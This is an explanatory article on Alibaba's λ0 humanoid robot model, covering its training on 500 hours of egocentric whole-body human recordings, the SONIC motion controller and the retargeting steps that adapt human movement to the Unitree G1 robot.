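# λ0: Alibaba's humanoid robot model trained on human movement

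## What λ0 is, who made it and what was released

λ0 (lambda-zero) is an artificial intelligence model that controls a humanoid robot. From a camera image and a written instruction it works out how the robot should walk, bend, reach and use its hands, all as one coordinated movement. Two parts of the Chinese technology group Alibaba presented it in the autumn of 2026: Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, and Alibaba Token Hub. The unusual thing about λ0 is its training. Robot models of this kind usually learn from recordings of robots, and somebody has to steer the robot through every one of those recordings. λ0 learned much of its whole-body movement from people. They did everyday tasks for 500 hours in total while wearing a camera and motion trackers, with no robot nearby, and recordings of an actual robot came in only at the last stage of training.

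The team has described the model in two papers. At the end of September 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues introduced λ0 and its dataset, HumanVerse-500, in *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026). *λ0* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed in October and uses the shorter name HumanVerse for the dataset. Both papers report the same headline result, a 62.5% success rate on four tasks with a real robot. The October paper adds a method for correcting recorded human movement so that the robot's hands end up in the right place. It also adds tests in which a robot attempts a task after training on human recordings of that task but no robot recordings of it.

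Press coverage followed within weeks. Le Fil Robotique published *Amap met en open source Lambda-0, un modèle humanoïde corps entier* (2026) on 24 October, and TechNode published *Alibaba’s Amap unveils humanoid model that learns whole-body tasks from human movements* (2026) on 26 October.

The team explains in a footnote to the October paper that the Greek letter λ in the name looks like 人, the Chinese character for "human", and stands for learning from everyday human experience. Names with a Greek letter and a small number are fairly common among robot models, and the models the team compares with λ0 include π0.5 and Ψ0.

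### The makers and Alibaba's other robot models

Amap (2026), best known for maps and navigation, describes itself in a press release about its robot software as Alibaba's location-based services platform. The lesser-known Alibaba Token Hub is a business group within Alibaba, according to Le Fil Robotique. It evidently hosts research, since Chongyang Xu of Sichuan University, the first author of the September paper, did the work there as an intern. Yilun Chen led the project, and Mu Xu and Steven Hoi supervised it. Data teams from Alibaba and Amap supported the recording of people.

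Alibaba had announced two other families of robot models earlier in the year. The journalist Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* that Alibaba's research unit Tongyi Lab had launched one of them, the Qwen Robot Suite, on 16 June. The suite has three models: Qwen-RobotNav navigates through a space, Qwen-RobotWorld predicts in video how a scene will develop, and Qwen-RobotManip carries out physical actions. Selected business customers of Alibaba's cloud service were already trying the suite when it launched.

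Amap's own family, ABot, gained five new models in July. In *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body*, Cao (2026) reports that Amap criticized the industry for improving single models that shared neither data nor experience, and presented ABot as one connected system. ABot-N1 steers a robot across a city with ordinary cameras and basic road data. ABot-M0.5 lets a robot grasp things while it walks. ABot-C0, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe, controls the movement of four-legged robots. Chen and Cao both wrote for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, and relied on the company for their accounts of what the models can do.

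It is unclear how Alibaba means to fit λ0 in with these model families, and the October paper cites neither. But the team built λ0 on Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of the model underneath Qwen-RobotManip, and Mu Xu's name is also on the ABot-C0 paper. For ABot-M0.5, Amap separated movement from manipulation, and Cao reports the company's view that this separation allows a robot to grasp smoothly while walking. The λ0 team took the opposite approach and used a single model to determine the steps, posture and grip together.

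### The basic terms, with a bottle and a bin

In one of the team's tests of λ0, the robot has to pick up a bottle from a table, carry it to a pedal bin, press the pedal to open the lid, and drop the bottle in. Roboticists call this kind of work loco-manipulation, because the robot must move around and handle objects, often at the same time. A robot with wheels and an arm could carry the bottle to the bin but would have no foot to press the pedal. A humanoid can use its foot, but it has to stay upright and keep hold of the bottle while it does so, and a slight lean at the wrong moment spoils the drop.

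A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot sees and senses into its next actions. It learns details such as how far from the bin to stop and when to let go from demonstrations rather than hand-written rules. A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task, such as carrying a bottle to the bin and dropping it in. The recording pairs the camera image at each moment with the demonstrator's movement at that moment. Training adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements from similar images. Developers hope that, with enough variety in the demonstrations, the policy will also cope with a bottle or bin in a new place.

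To record a robot demonstration, somebody has to get the robot to do the task before it has learned how. This is usually done by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. For λ0, the operator wore a PICO 4 Ultra virtual-reality headset, five body trackers and a pair of sensor gloves. Software converted the operator's steps and hand movements into commands for the robot, while a camera on the robot's head filmed the result. Teleoperation records what a policy needs, which is the robot's own view and actions, but every demonstration requires a working robot. Shi, Peng and colleagues go further in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, writing that hardware and safety limits confine the method to laboratories. (Jin Chen worked on both that study and λ0, so this is not an independent opinion.) A policy trained only on demonstrations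 from one laboratory has had little chance to learn about other settings, such as kitchens.

The alternative is to film a person throwing the bottle away, using a camera that the person wears. Video taken from the viewpoint of the person or robot doing the task is called egocentric. An egocentric video of the bottle task shows the table, then a hand closing on the bottle, then the bin coming nearer. This is roughly what a robot would see from its own head, so researchers prefer it to video from a camera in the corner of the room. But it leaves a large gap in the training data, because the wearer's legs and trunk are mostly out of the picture. Earlier work recovered the path of the wrists and fingers from egocentric video and trained policies on that. This may be enough for a robot arm on a bench, but the bottle task also involves walking and shifting weight onto one leg, so the λ0 team recorded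 the movement of the whole body alongside the video.

λ0 belongs to a type of policy with the name vision–language–action model, or VLA. The builders of a VLA take a model that already reads images and text and extend it so that it puts out robot actions. For λ0 the starting model was Qwen3.5-2B, where "2B" stands for roughly two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The team attached a second component to it that generates the actions. A model with this background has already met the word "bottle" and a great many pictures of bottles, so the demonstrations can concentrate on movement. λ0 does not drive the robot's motors itself, however. It issues a compact code for the movement it wants, and a separate controller, SONIC, carries that movement out and keeps the robot balanced. If the robot stays on its feet at the pedal, much of the credit belongs to SONIC, which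 other researchers developed.

The October paper also calls λ0 a foundation model. The term comes from language AI and refers to a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It fits how the team trained λ0, first on general human movement and then on a particular robot. It is a generous description of what λ0 has done so far, because the team tested the finished model on only four real-world tasks with one type of robot. The tasks were the bottle task, putting a toy into a box, carrying a box of parts with both hands and pushing a chair under a table.

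Such tests produce two scores. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. In the bottle task, the bottle must lie fully inside the bin and the robot must stand unaided, with both conditions holding for three seconds. A trial cannot count as a success if a person touches the robot, the bottle or the surroundings after the start. Task progress gives credit for individual steps, out of 100 points, even when the task as a whole fails. The October paper sets the points for the bottle task as follows.

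| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Approach the bottle | 10 |
| Grasp it stably | 15 |
| Lift it clear of the table | 15 |
| Arrive at the bin | 15 |
| Press the pedal and open the lid | 20 |
| Release the bottle into the bin | 20 |
| Remain stable afterwards | 5 |

A progress score should not be read as a success rate. A robot that does everything correctly until the lid is open, then drops the bottle on the floor, earns 75 points for a task it has failed. The two measures can even rank robots in opposite orders. Suppose one robot completes four of ten trials and loses the bottle straight after grasping it in the other six, earning 25 points each time. Its success rate is 40% and its average progress is 55. A second robot opens the lid in all ten trials but misses the bin every time, so its success rate is zero and its average progress is 75. Someone who wants the bottle in the bin will prefer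 the first robot, but a researcher may well learn more from the second, since its failures all occur at the same step.

### The robot and its hands

The real-world tests used the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree with 29 joints, not counting the hands. The team used BrainCo's Revo2 hands, which have separate fingers, and each hand takes six commands. A human hand can move in far more ways, and Dyn-HaMR, the outside software that the team ran on its human recordings, estimates the positions of 21 joints in each hand. The Revo2 can close around a bottle but cannot copy a person's grip joint by joint, so anyone training it on human recordings has to decide what the nearest equivalent is.

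The team mounted a GoPro HERO13, an ordinary action camera, on the G1's head. The people who recorded HumanVerse wore the same model. The camera is the robot's only source of information about the table, the bottle and the bin. λ0 also receives 44 numbers about the robot's own condition. 29 give the positions of the body joints, twelve give the hand commands (six for each side), and three give the direction of gravity relative to the body, which shows whether the robot is leaning. None of them measures touch or force, so when the fingers close, the camera image has to show whether the bottle is in them.

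### What is public

In the abstract of the September paper, the team said it would release code, models and data. The October paper links to a code repository and a project homepage but does not mention releasing the trained model or the dataset.

Press accounts differ on what was released. TechNode reports that the project released configuration code for the data-collection hardware, together with sample data. Le Fil Robotique reports that Amap made λ0 open source, with code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify software, including commercially. TechNode's narrower description is safer to rely on, because Le Fil Robotique's article is a machine-written summary of a piece in Pandaily, an outlet that covers Chinese technology, and gets other points wrong. It says λ0 was trained solely on human data, although the last training stage uses robot demonstrations.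 It also reports the 62.5% success rate as the result for seven tasks that a robot performed after learning from human data alone, but that figure is for the four tasks that λ0 attempted after its robot training.

"Open source" can refer to a model's code, its weights or its dataset. The code may be for recording data, training the model or running it. The weights are the parameter values at the end of training, and without them nobody can run λ0 as the team tested it. A dataset release could mean a few sample recordings or all 500 hours. Neither outlet lists the weights or the complete HumanVerse dataset among the released items. Their availability is unconfirmed, so it would be premature to call λ0 an open model that others can download and use.

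With the items TechNode lists, a laboratory could assemble a similar recording kit and see what the data look like, but rebuilding λ0 would take much more. The first stage of training uses seven public datasets of hand movement, so outsiders could repeat it. The second stage requires HumanVerse, and the third requires the team's teleoperated demonstrations on the G1. It is unclear whether the "data" promised in September included those demonstrations.

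Outsiders could use the released training code and weights together to determine which training procedure produced the model behind the published results. The September and October papers describe the first stage differently. In the September paper, the component that generates actions takes part in that stage, but in the October paper the team introduces it only in the second. The October paper also adds a correction of human movement before the second stage. Yet both papers report scores on the four real-world tasks that are identical to the decimal, and the October paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the September paper described the training loosely, or the team carried the earlier scores over.

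## Recording people instead of robots

Each recording in HumanVerse, the dataset for λ0's second training stage, combines egocentric video with the movements of the wearer's body and both hands. These are synchronized, so a researcher can match any moment in the video to the positions of the knees, trunk, wrists and fingers. The team calls these recordings whole-body human data.

The clock is part of the definition because a policy learns by pairing pictures with movements. If the movement track lags behind the video by a fifth of a second, the recorded position of someone walking at one metre per second is 20 centimetres away from where the picture shows them. A policy trained on such pairs would tend to reach for things at the wrong moment.

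### A saucepan on a low shelf

Researchers already had several ways to record people. The differences between them show when a person walks up to a kitchen cupboard, crouches, takes a saucepan from the bottom shelf, stands up and carries it to a table.

When someone wearing a camera reaches down to move a pan on a shelf, plain egocentric video shows only the shelf rising in the frame, a hand coming into view and the pan moving. A viewer may not be able to tell whether the wearer squatted, knelt or bent at the waist, and the file holds no joint positions for a policy to imitate. Video like this is plentiful. In a comparison of datasets, *ACE-Data-0* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists Ego4D, a well-known collection, as having 3,670 hours from 931 wearers and no body or hand tracking.

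Other collections add hand positions, including EgoDex, which covers 829 hours of table-top work recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset. But if someone takes a pan from a low shelf and carries it to a table, hand labels alone show only a wrist moving down to the shelf and back up. The person could have squatted, knelt or bent at the waist, and a humanoid that picks the wrong movement may fall over. The walk to the table is even harder to recover. If the labels give the hand's position only relative to the camera, they barely change while the person crosses the kitchen, because the hand holding the pan stays nearly still in the camera's view.

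Optical motion capture can record the missing legs. Cameras around a room follow markers on the body and measure the crouch very accurately. But the cameras have to be installed, so the recording usually takes place in a laboratory with a prop cupboard. Cao and colleagues object that these sparse rooms lack the clutter, tight spaces and variety of objects that make real homes difficult. Some of the resulting datasets also lack egocentric video, including GRAB, which precisely tracks bodies, hands and objects. Cao and colleagues have since used optical capture in furnished homes, recording every moment from more than eight viewpoints, but their 150 hours come from only two environments.

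HumanVerse is somewhat less accurate but allows recording almost anywhere, including in the wearer's own kitchen. Its record of the errand would include the view of the shelf, the crouch and the hand on the pan.

### What the wearer carries

The wearer's GoPro sits on a neck mount, at about the height of the one on the robot's head. The G1 is much shorter than most adults, so a camera on a person's forehead would film the shelf and the table from too high. *EgoAlign* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same group, matched the cameras on person and robot at roughly 1.3 metres above the ground.

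A camera worn on the neck turns with the trunk, so the video does not show when the wearer glances sideways at the table before turning. This matters less for the G1, which has no neck joint and whose camera also turns only with its body. Using a single camera is a more serious limitation. Jiang and colleagues found that a downward-facing camera at this height covered only the next two metres, so they added a second, level camera for distant targets. HumanVerse uses one GoPro to cover both the pan and the route to the table.

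People wore a PICO 4 Ultra headset, which the robot's operators also used, and body trackers to record their movement. In the companion study, each person wore five trackers, on the wrists, ankles and waist. *λ₀*, the October paper, does not list the tracker positions for HumanVerse but mentions trackers on the wrists.

Collectors receive a prompt that names an activity and decide for themselves how to do it. Someone asked to put the pan on the table chooses which path to take, how to crouch and how to grip the pan. The recording includes the approach, any shuffling of the feet and any correction after a clumsy first attempt. These parts are useful because a robot will also approach objects from awkward angles and miss its first grasp. A script with a fixed starting position and a single correct movement would have removed most of them.

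For each episode, the GoPro records a spoken description of the task, which the team transcribes into a single written instruction for the whole episode. The instruction for the errand would cover everything from the first step to the table, without marking when the crouch ends or the hand closes. On-site checks flag interruptions, missing data streams and calibration failures while the collector can still repeat the recording.

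### From two devices to one record

The GoPro and the PICO system keep time separately. For each episode the team looks for a single offset, Δ, that links them:

t_PICO = t_GoPro + Δ

If Δ is 2.4 seconds, the picture that the GoPro stamps at 10.0 seconds belongs with the body pose that the PICO system stamps at 12.4 seconds. The capture times provide a first guess. To refine it, the team compares how fast the camera rotates, measured by the GoPro's gyroscope, with how fast the body rotates, measured by the trackers. Both speeds peak when the wearer turns from the cupboard to the table. Software then uses cross-correlation to line up the two curves. It slides one along the other, multiplies them point by point and adds up the results. The sum is largest at the shift where the peaks line up, and that shift gives the offset.

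The method has little to match when the wearer stands almost still, and one offset per episode cannot correct for clocks that drift apart during the recording. Drift should matter little over a minute or so. The team stores a measure of how good the match was with each episode, then converts the video and the body movement to a common series of time points, using only the period that both devices recorded.

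The PICO system gives the positions of 24 body joints. If HumanVerse used the same five trackers as the companion study, software has to infer most of those joints, because no device is worn on a knee or an elbow. It estimates the bend of the knee from the positions of the ankle and waist and from how human bodies usually move.

The fingers carry no sensors, so the team uses Dyn-HaMR to estimate the 21 joints of each hand from the GoPro video. Because the camera moves with the wearer, the software has to separate the hand's movement from the wearer's, using a second program, ViPE, to reconstruct the camera's path.

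The team then stores each hand's path in two ways. The first records the hand's position relative to the camera at that moment, which makes it easy to check the estimate by drawing the hand over the picture. The second records the position relative to a fixed point, the camera's first valid position in the episode, so the data includes the hand's movement across the kitchen. The team records finger positions relative to the wrist and palm and adjusts them for hand size, so that large and small hands making the same grip produce similar numbers.

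Hands often disappear from view, especially in a task like this one, where the wearer's fingers may go behind the rim of the pan or into the cupboard. The team marks those moments with a mask, a list of which measurements are valid, and excludes the invalid ones from training. Body and hands have separate masks, so the crouch remains usable when the hand is out of sight. Leaving the gaps unfilled avoids teaching the policy invented finger movements, but the record can be missing the hand at the moment of the grasp.

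### How much 500 hours is

HumanVerse contains 500 hours in 32,993 episodes, the same figures Xu and colleagues reported in the September paper. Episodes average about 55 seconds, which is long enough to fetch the pan and put it down, but not to cook a meal. However, episodes are not a standard unit. Cao and colleagues divide their 150 hours into 75,000 episodes averaging about seven seconds, although their recordings follow longer chains of household activity.

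The team sorts the episodes into 827 task types, including cleaning, cooking, laundry, personal care and moving large objects. Each type has an average of about 40 episodes, totalling about 36 minutes. The settings are homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor areas. The dataset has 87 million pose frames, or around 48 per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of tasks and places is a better guide than the frame count to how much a policy could learn.

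The number of people recorded would also be useful to know, because people differ in height, gait and habits. The team thanks 16 data collectors by name in the October paper but does not say how many people wore the equipment. If those 16 recorded everything, they averaged about 31 hours each. By comparison, Nymeria, an earlier dataset of daily activities, has 300 hours from 264 people.

The total excludes three other sources of training data: the public hand datasets from the first stage, the robot demonstrations, and the human demonstrations that the team recorded for specific test tasks. It is therefore a fair count of the general human recordings, but λ0 trained on fewer hours of them. The team counted the hours before converting the recordings to robot movement and removing invalid material. It also held back 1,521 episodes (just under 5% of the total, or about 23 hours at the average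 length) to test the model's predictions on unfamiliar recordings. The papers do not give the number of usable hours that remained.

### Larger collections and more precise ones

Several human datasets are far larger than HumanVerse. In the October paper, the team compares it with EgoDex, EgoScale, EgoSuite-Open100K and others, including NymeriaPlus, an upgraded version of Nymeria. EgoScale has 20,854 hours, about 42 times as many as HumanVerse, but its movement labels cover wrists and hands. Nymeria has full-body movement, which Cao and colleagues rate as motion-capture quality, but they list no hand tracking for it.

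Lightwheel plans for EgoSuite-Open100K to contain 100,000 hours, of which 10,000 were available when it announced the collection in August 2026. The dataset pages still list the planned totals of 90,000 hours for *EgoStandard* and 10,000 for *EgoPro*, which adds cameras on the wrists. Lightwheel plans to include full-body movement data with 12,000 of the 100,000 hours. The company refers users to a changing list of files for the amount currently online.

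The team's comparison omits *Xperience-10M*, a dataset with 10,000 hours of first-person recordings that include both hand and full-body movement. It is twenty times as long as HumanVerse, although users must sign an agreement to get access. Cao and colleagues class its body and hand tracks as estimated or device-tracked, a description that also fits HumanVerse. Another large dataset came out in November, after the October paper. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that NVIDIA released a tenth of its million-hour Human-1M collection, with head and hand tracking.

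Smaller projects have recorded more about each movement. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of mainly professional activities, with first-person video, whole-body movement, detailed finger movement and touch. Its wearable equipment is suited to everyday settings, and its descriptions divide each task into steps. ACE-Data-0, a 150-hour dataset by Cao and colleagues, contains optical measurements of the body and hands, along with touch, sound and the path of every object.

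| Dataset | Hours | Body movement | Hand movement | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | None | None | No |
| EgoDex | 829 | Upper body | Tracked by headset | No |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | Not reported | Wrists and hands | No |
| Human-1M, public part | 100,000 | Head only | Tracked | Not reported |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | 100,000 planned | Full body in 12,000 | 3D hand pose | Not reported |
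| Xperience-10M | 10,000 | Full body, estimated or device-tracked | Estimated or device-tracked | No |
| Nymeria | 300 | Full body, measured | None | No |
| HumanVerse | 500 | Full body, consumer trackers | Estimated from video | No |
| EgoExplorer | 100 | Full body, reconstructed from few sensors | Detailed finger movement | Yes |
| ACE-Data-0 | 150 | Full body, measured | Measured | Yes |

HumanVerse's advantage for λ0 is that the team matched the camera to the G1 from the start and processed the recordings for the controller that drives the robot. Among other datasets with whole-body movement, some are larger and some are more precise. A laboratory with a different robot would benefit less from the matching and might do better with one of those.

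Robots can also be recorded on this scale. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), a joint project with Unitree and Hugging Face, offers more than 500 hours of recordings from humanoid robots doing chores such as sweeping floors, washing clothes and hanging up keys. These recordings don't need to be translated from a human body to a robot's. The argument for HumanVerse therefore has to rest on the cost and variety of human recordings.

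### Errors in the recordings

The hand data is the least reliable part of the recordings. When someone holds a pan, a single camera captures the front of the hand, but the position of the fingers behind the handle has to be inferred. Distance is also uncertain, because a small hand close to the lens can look the same as a larger one further away. The team checks its estimates by drawing the reconstructed hand over the video. This shows when the hand is too far to the left, but a hand at the wrong distance can still line up with the image.

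Neither paper gives a figure in centimetres for the accuracy of the recorded hands. The team measures errors in its later conversion step by comparing the robot's hands with targets taken from the human recording, so those errors would not include mistakes in the recording itself. There is good reason to expect such mistakes, because Cao and colleagues tested more than 30 methods for reconstructing bodies, hands and touch, and found substantial weaknesses when hands touched objects, when something blocked the view and when the camera moved. The λ0 team is evidently aware of the problem, because it chose sensor gloves for its robot demonstrations on the grounds that they capture hand poses reliably when the fingers are out of sight.

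Better hand data are becoming available. According to 智东西's *诺亦腾机器人高精度手部数据开放* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Noitom Robotics released HiPHI-Hand in November. It pairs first-person video with hand positions measured to less than a millimetre. NVIDIA has already used it to train EgoHand, a free model that reconstructs hands from one camera. The λ0 team keeps its raw recordings, so it could improve the hand tracks by running newer software on the old video instead of recording people again, although the software would still have to guess the positions of fingers that never appeared on camera.

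The team cautions that its body tracks are not equivalent to optical motion capture. A tracker that slips down an ankle, or an error in the assumed length of a shin, changes where the software puts the knee. Careful processing can reduce such errors considerably. Zhang first fixes each wearer's body measurements and the way the sensors sit on the body, then fills in the joints that no sensor covers. This cut the error in body positions by 71.9% compared with the best alternative in the tests. The result shows how much the calculations matter when a few sensors have to track a whole body, though it doesn't measure the accuracy of the PICO system.

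HumanVerse also has no record of touch or force. An empty saucepan and a full one may produce similar pictures and joint positions even though the wearer grips them very differently. Better hand-tracking software cannot recover this missing information.

### The people on camera

The team does not mention informed consent, an ethics review or face blurring in the September or October paper. The collectors obviously knew they were recording, but a camera worn in shops, offices, homes and outdoor areas will also film other people, and the GoPro records sound. The team replaces the wearer's forearms with robot arms in the video to make it look more like the robot's own view, but this does not protect the privacy of passers-by.

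Lightwheel, by contrast, says on its dataset pages that all participants gave informed consent to the recording, labelling and controlled release of their data. It also says that it used software to blur faces, licence plates and other identifying details, and had people check the results. The λ0 team may have taken similar precautions without describing them. Such precautions would matter more if the team releases the full dataset, as it has promised, because anyone who downloads it would be able to see people in the background of the recordings.

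## Turning human movement into robot commands

A G1 that exactly copies a human movement from HumanVerse will often miss the object. Suppose someone takes hold of a cup on a table 75 centimetres high, with their hand 85 centimetres above the floor. Jiang and colleagues give the G1's height from foot joint to head joint as 1.25 metres and their human reference skeleton's as 1.55 metres, so the robot is about four fifths of the person's size. If it bends every joint by the same angle as the person, its hand reaches roughly four fifths of the height, or 69 centimetres, which is below the tabletop, so it hits the table's edge. When Jiang and colleagues tried uncorrected movement on a real robot, its hand was more than 10 centimetres too low and bumped into a basket or the table instead of entering the gap under the basket's handle.

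The embodiment gap is roboticists' term for the differences that stop a robot from simply copying a person. Height is the most obvious. Shi and colleagues also include limb proportions, joint limits and the camera's view, which shows skin and sleeves for a person and metal for a robot. The dynamics differ too, because the G1 carries its weight in different places and has motors instead of muscles. A person's way of swaying or recovering from a stumble may therefore not work for it. Human recordings also lack the robot's joint positions and direction of lean, which λ0 needs as inputs, so somebody has to calculate what these would have been.

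Retargeting means converting recorded human movement into movement that a particular robot can make. In their earlier work, Shi and colleagues kept only what the human and robot bodies had in common. They recorded how the wrists moved from one moment to the next, and reduced walking to a short list of commands such as forward, sideways, turn and squat. This avoids many problems caused by differences in body size, but the list has no command for putting a foot on a pedal. The λ0 team wanted to keep the movement of the whole body, so it used SONIC's way of describing movement, which the robot could already carry out.

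### How SONIC learned to move

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a single controller to imitate human movement in general. Earlier projects had often built separate controllers for walking, dancing or getting up from the floor. The researchers started with 700 hours of motion capture and converted it to the G1's body with existing retargeting software. After they removed movements the robot could not physically make, such as climbing stairs, 611 hours remained.

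The controller then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. At each moment the score depended on how closely the simulated robot matched the clip. One part of it covered the head, wrists and ankles:

r = exp(−E / 0.1²)

Here E is the average squared distance, in square metres, between those five points and their targets. A perfect match earns 1. If every point is 10 centimetres off, the reward falls to 0.37, but at 4 centimetres it is still 0.85. Removing the last few centimetres of error therefore raised the reward only a little, which may help explain why the λ0 team had to work on that error separately. Other parts of the score rewarded the right posture and speed and penalized jerky commands.

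SONIC learned balance in the same way, because a robot lying on the floor cannot match a clip of someone walking. During training, the researchers varied the friction of the floor, shifted the robot's centre of mass and pushed it at random. Training took seven days on 128 graphics processors. The finished controller has 42 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as λ0's starting model.

On a real G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 test movements. The average error was 2.6 centimetres across the body and 5.4 centimetres at the feet. The robot also kept its balance when the researchers dropped an object weighing about 11 kilograms onto it from above its head. The success rates are based on a generous standard, since an attempt fails only if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot is more than 25 centimetres off. Movements with a lot of ground contact remained difficult, and SONIC failed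 at crawling like a zombie and sitting cross-legged.

### From a movement to 64 numbers

SONIC compresses the movement it is about to make into a motion token. For a human recording, a neural network called an encoder converts the positions of the person's joints over the next ten frames, about a fifth of a second, into 64 numbers. SONIC then rounds each number to one of 32 levels, so a token holds 320 bits. SONIC produces a new token 50 times a second.

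Another encoder does the same for robot movement, using the G1's joint angles and speeds over about the next second. Luo and colleagues trained both on matching clips, in which a person and a G1 make the same movement, and penalized any difference between the two tokens:

‖z_robot − z_human‖²

As a result, SONIC can convert a recording of a person directly into a token for a similar G1 movement, so some retargeting is built into the controller. This retargeting preserves the general form of a reach, but it cannot preserve the hand's position relative to the cup because SONIC has no information about the cup.

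To carry out a token, SONIC uses a decoder, which combines the 64 numbers with the robot's recent physical state:

joint targets = D(token, recent state)

The state covers the last ten control steps and includes joint angles, joint speeds, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity and SONIC's own previous commands. The decoder produces a target angle for each of the 29 joints 50 times a second, and the motors pull the joints towards those angles. The same token can lead to different commands depending on the state. If the robot starts to tip forward during a reach, the decoder can change the targets for the ankles and hips while the arm continues towards the cup.

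### What λ0 leaves to SONIC

λ0 chooses the movement by predicting motion tokens, and SONIC executes it. SONIC receives neither the camera image nor the instruction, so it cannot tell whether there is a cup in front of the robot. It also follows movements relative to the robot's own body and does not keep to a path through the room. If the robot drifts to the left on its way to the table, λ0 has to use the camera image to choose steps that bring it back. The fingers are outside SONIC's control altogether, because λ0 sends its twelve hand commands directly to the Revo2 hands.

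λ0 could have predicted the position of each body part instead. Luo and colleagues compared the two approaches by training another vision–language–action model, GR00T N1.5, to produce either motion tokens or explicit body poses. Across three tasks, the average success rate was 68% with tokens and 27% with poses. In a task much like λ0's bottle test, but with a drinks can, the robot succeeded in six of ten trials with tokens and in none with poses. The researchers think that tokens are easier to learn because they are compact, whereas small mistakes in a predicted pose can grow into large errors of movement. With only 10 to 20 trials per task the exact difference is uncertain, but it is large enough to support the λ0 team's choice.

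This arrangement depends on accurate training data. If the token paired with a picture of a cup makes SONIC put the hand 15 centimetres too low, λ0 will learn to output that token, and SONIC will repeat the error. The team therefore has to check where the robot's hand ends up after SONIC executes the token.

### Correcting the reach

The October paper describes action alignment, a three-step correction done on a computer before λ0 is trained. Two companion studies from the same group explain the details. They are the study by Jiang and colleagues and *EgoHumanoid-V2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *EgoHumanoid-V2* explains how to choose the point that the robot's hand should reach.

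Horizontally, the target has the same position relative to the robot's pelvis as the person's palm had relative to theirs. Vertically, it is at the same height above the floor. Suppose the person's pelvis is at 95 centimetres and their palm at 85, which is 10 centimetres below the pelvis. If the robot's pelvis is at 75 centimetres, the target's height relative to it is:

−10 + 95 − 75 = +10 centimetres

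The robot must therefore reach above its pelvis for a cup that the person picked up from below their own. The target stays fixed through all three steps because the cup in the picture is not scaled down to match the robot.

The team first corrects the human reference, the moving skeleton that it will feed into SONIC. It makes a copy of this skeleton at the G1's size and adjusts the copy's pose until the hand reaches the target. In the version Jiang and colleagues used, software could change only the collar, shoulder and elbow, within set limits, and it penalized large or sudden changes. The team then applies the same angle changes to the full-size skeleton. That skeleton now appears to reach above the cup, but when SONIC reproduces the movement at the robot's size, the hand arrives much closer to the cup.

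In the basket task, rescaling the human skeleton reduced the average palm error in simulation from 14.3 to 6.5 centimetres. Some error remains because the G1's joints are in different places from the rescaled skeleton's and turn about different axes.

The next step corrects the robot's own movement by inverse kinematics, a calculation that starts from the desired position of the hand and works out which joint angles would put it there. Take a simple arm with an upper arm and forearm of 25 centimetres each, and a cup 40 centimetres from the shoulder. The angle θ at the elbow follows from the law of cosines:

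cos θ = (25² + 25² − 40²) / (2 × 25 × 25) = −0.28

This gives an angle of about 106°. If the cup were 55 centimetres away, the robot would have to lean from the waist, because the straight arm is only 50 centimetres long. A G1 has many more joints than this arm, so several combinations of joint angles may reach the same point, and the software looks for one that is smooth and close to the original movement. For tasks done with the hands, Chen and colleagues let the software change only the arms and waist. SONIC's robot encoder then turns the corrected movement into new tokens.

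Inverse kinematics uses only geometry to find a pose that puts the hand on the cup, ignoring the arm's weight, the strength of the motors and the need to balance. When SONIC executes the new tokens, the hand still misses by a few centimetres.

The last step therefore adjusts the tokens themselves. The team runs them through SONIC on a simulated G1, a test known as a rollout, and measures how far the palm is from its target at each moment. If the palm is 3 centimetres too low, the software looks for a change to the 64 numbers that should raise it by 3 centimetres. It does this by gradient steps, which means calculating how a tiny change in each number would affect the error and then moving all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. Chen and colleagues minimize

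‖Δê(z) − r‖²

where r is the correction that the palm needs and Δê(z) is the predicted effect of changing the token to z. To make the prediction, the software first uses SONIC's decoder to find out how the joint commands would change. A small neural network, the response model, then estimates how the simulated robot would actually move. The researchers trained it on pairs of simulated runs, one with the original tokens and one with slightly altered ones. After 400 gradient steps, a new rollout shows how much error is left, and the process starts again. They normally use eight rounds.

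The response model makes hand movements only slightly more accurate. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with the assumption that the hand moves exactly as the geometry predicts, the average error over 50 tasks rose from 4.10 to 4.25 centimetres. The model helped much more when the robot closed a drawer with its foot, reducing the error from 9.18 to 5.80 centimetres. Moving a foot disturbs the robot's balance more, so geometry alone predicts the result poorly. For the hands, most of the benefit evidently comes from running the simulation, measuring the error and trying again.

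### Why the correction happens in advance

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of using inverse kinematics to correct the arm while SONIC was controlling the robot. All 60 simulated runs were unstable, and in all 15 runs of the drawer task the robot fell before the movement had properly begun. One version kept the palms within 2.5 centimetres of their targets on average, but the robot was still visibly unsteady. SONIC coordinates all 29 joints, so replacing some of its commands leaves the others suited to a movement the robot is no longer making. The finding applies only to these three designs, but it gives the team a good reason to change the instructions SONIC receives rather than the commands it produces.

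Making the corrections in advance takes a lot of computing, but no additional people or robots. Chen and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds of processing per frame for inverse kinematics and eight rounds of token adjustment, with each machine processing three recordings at once. At that speed, the 87 million frames in HumanVerse would take one workstation about 500 days, or a hundred workstations five days. The estimate excludes the rescaling step and the final checks.

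### Choosing which version to keep

A change that brings the palm closer to the cup can also make the robot lean too far, so the team keeps the best valid result from any of the three steps. If none improves on the original, the team uses SONIC's direct reproduction of the person's movement.

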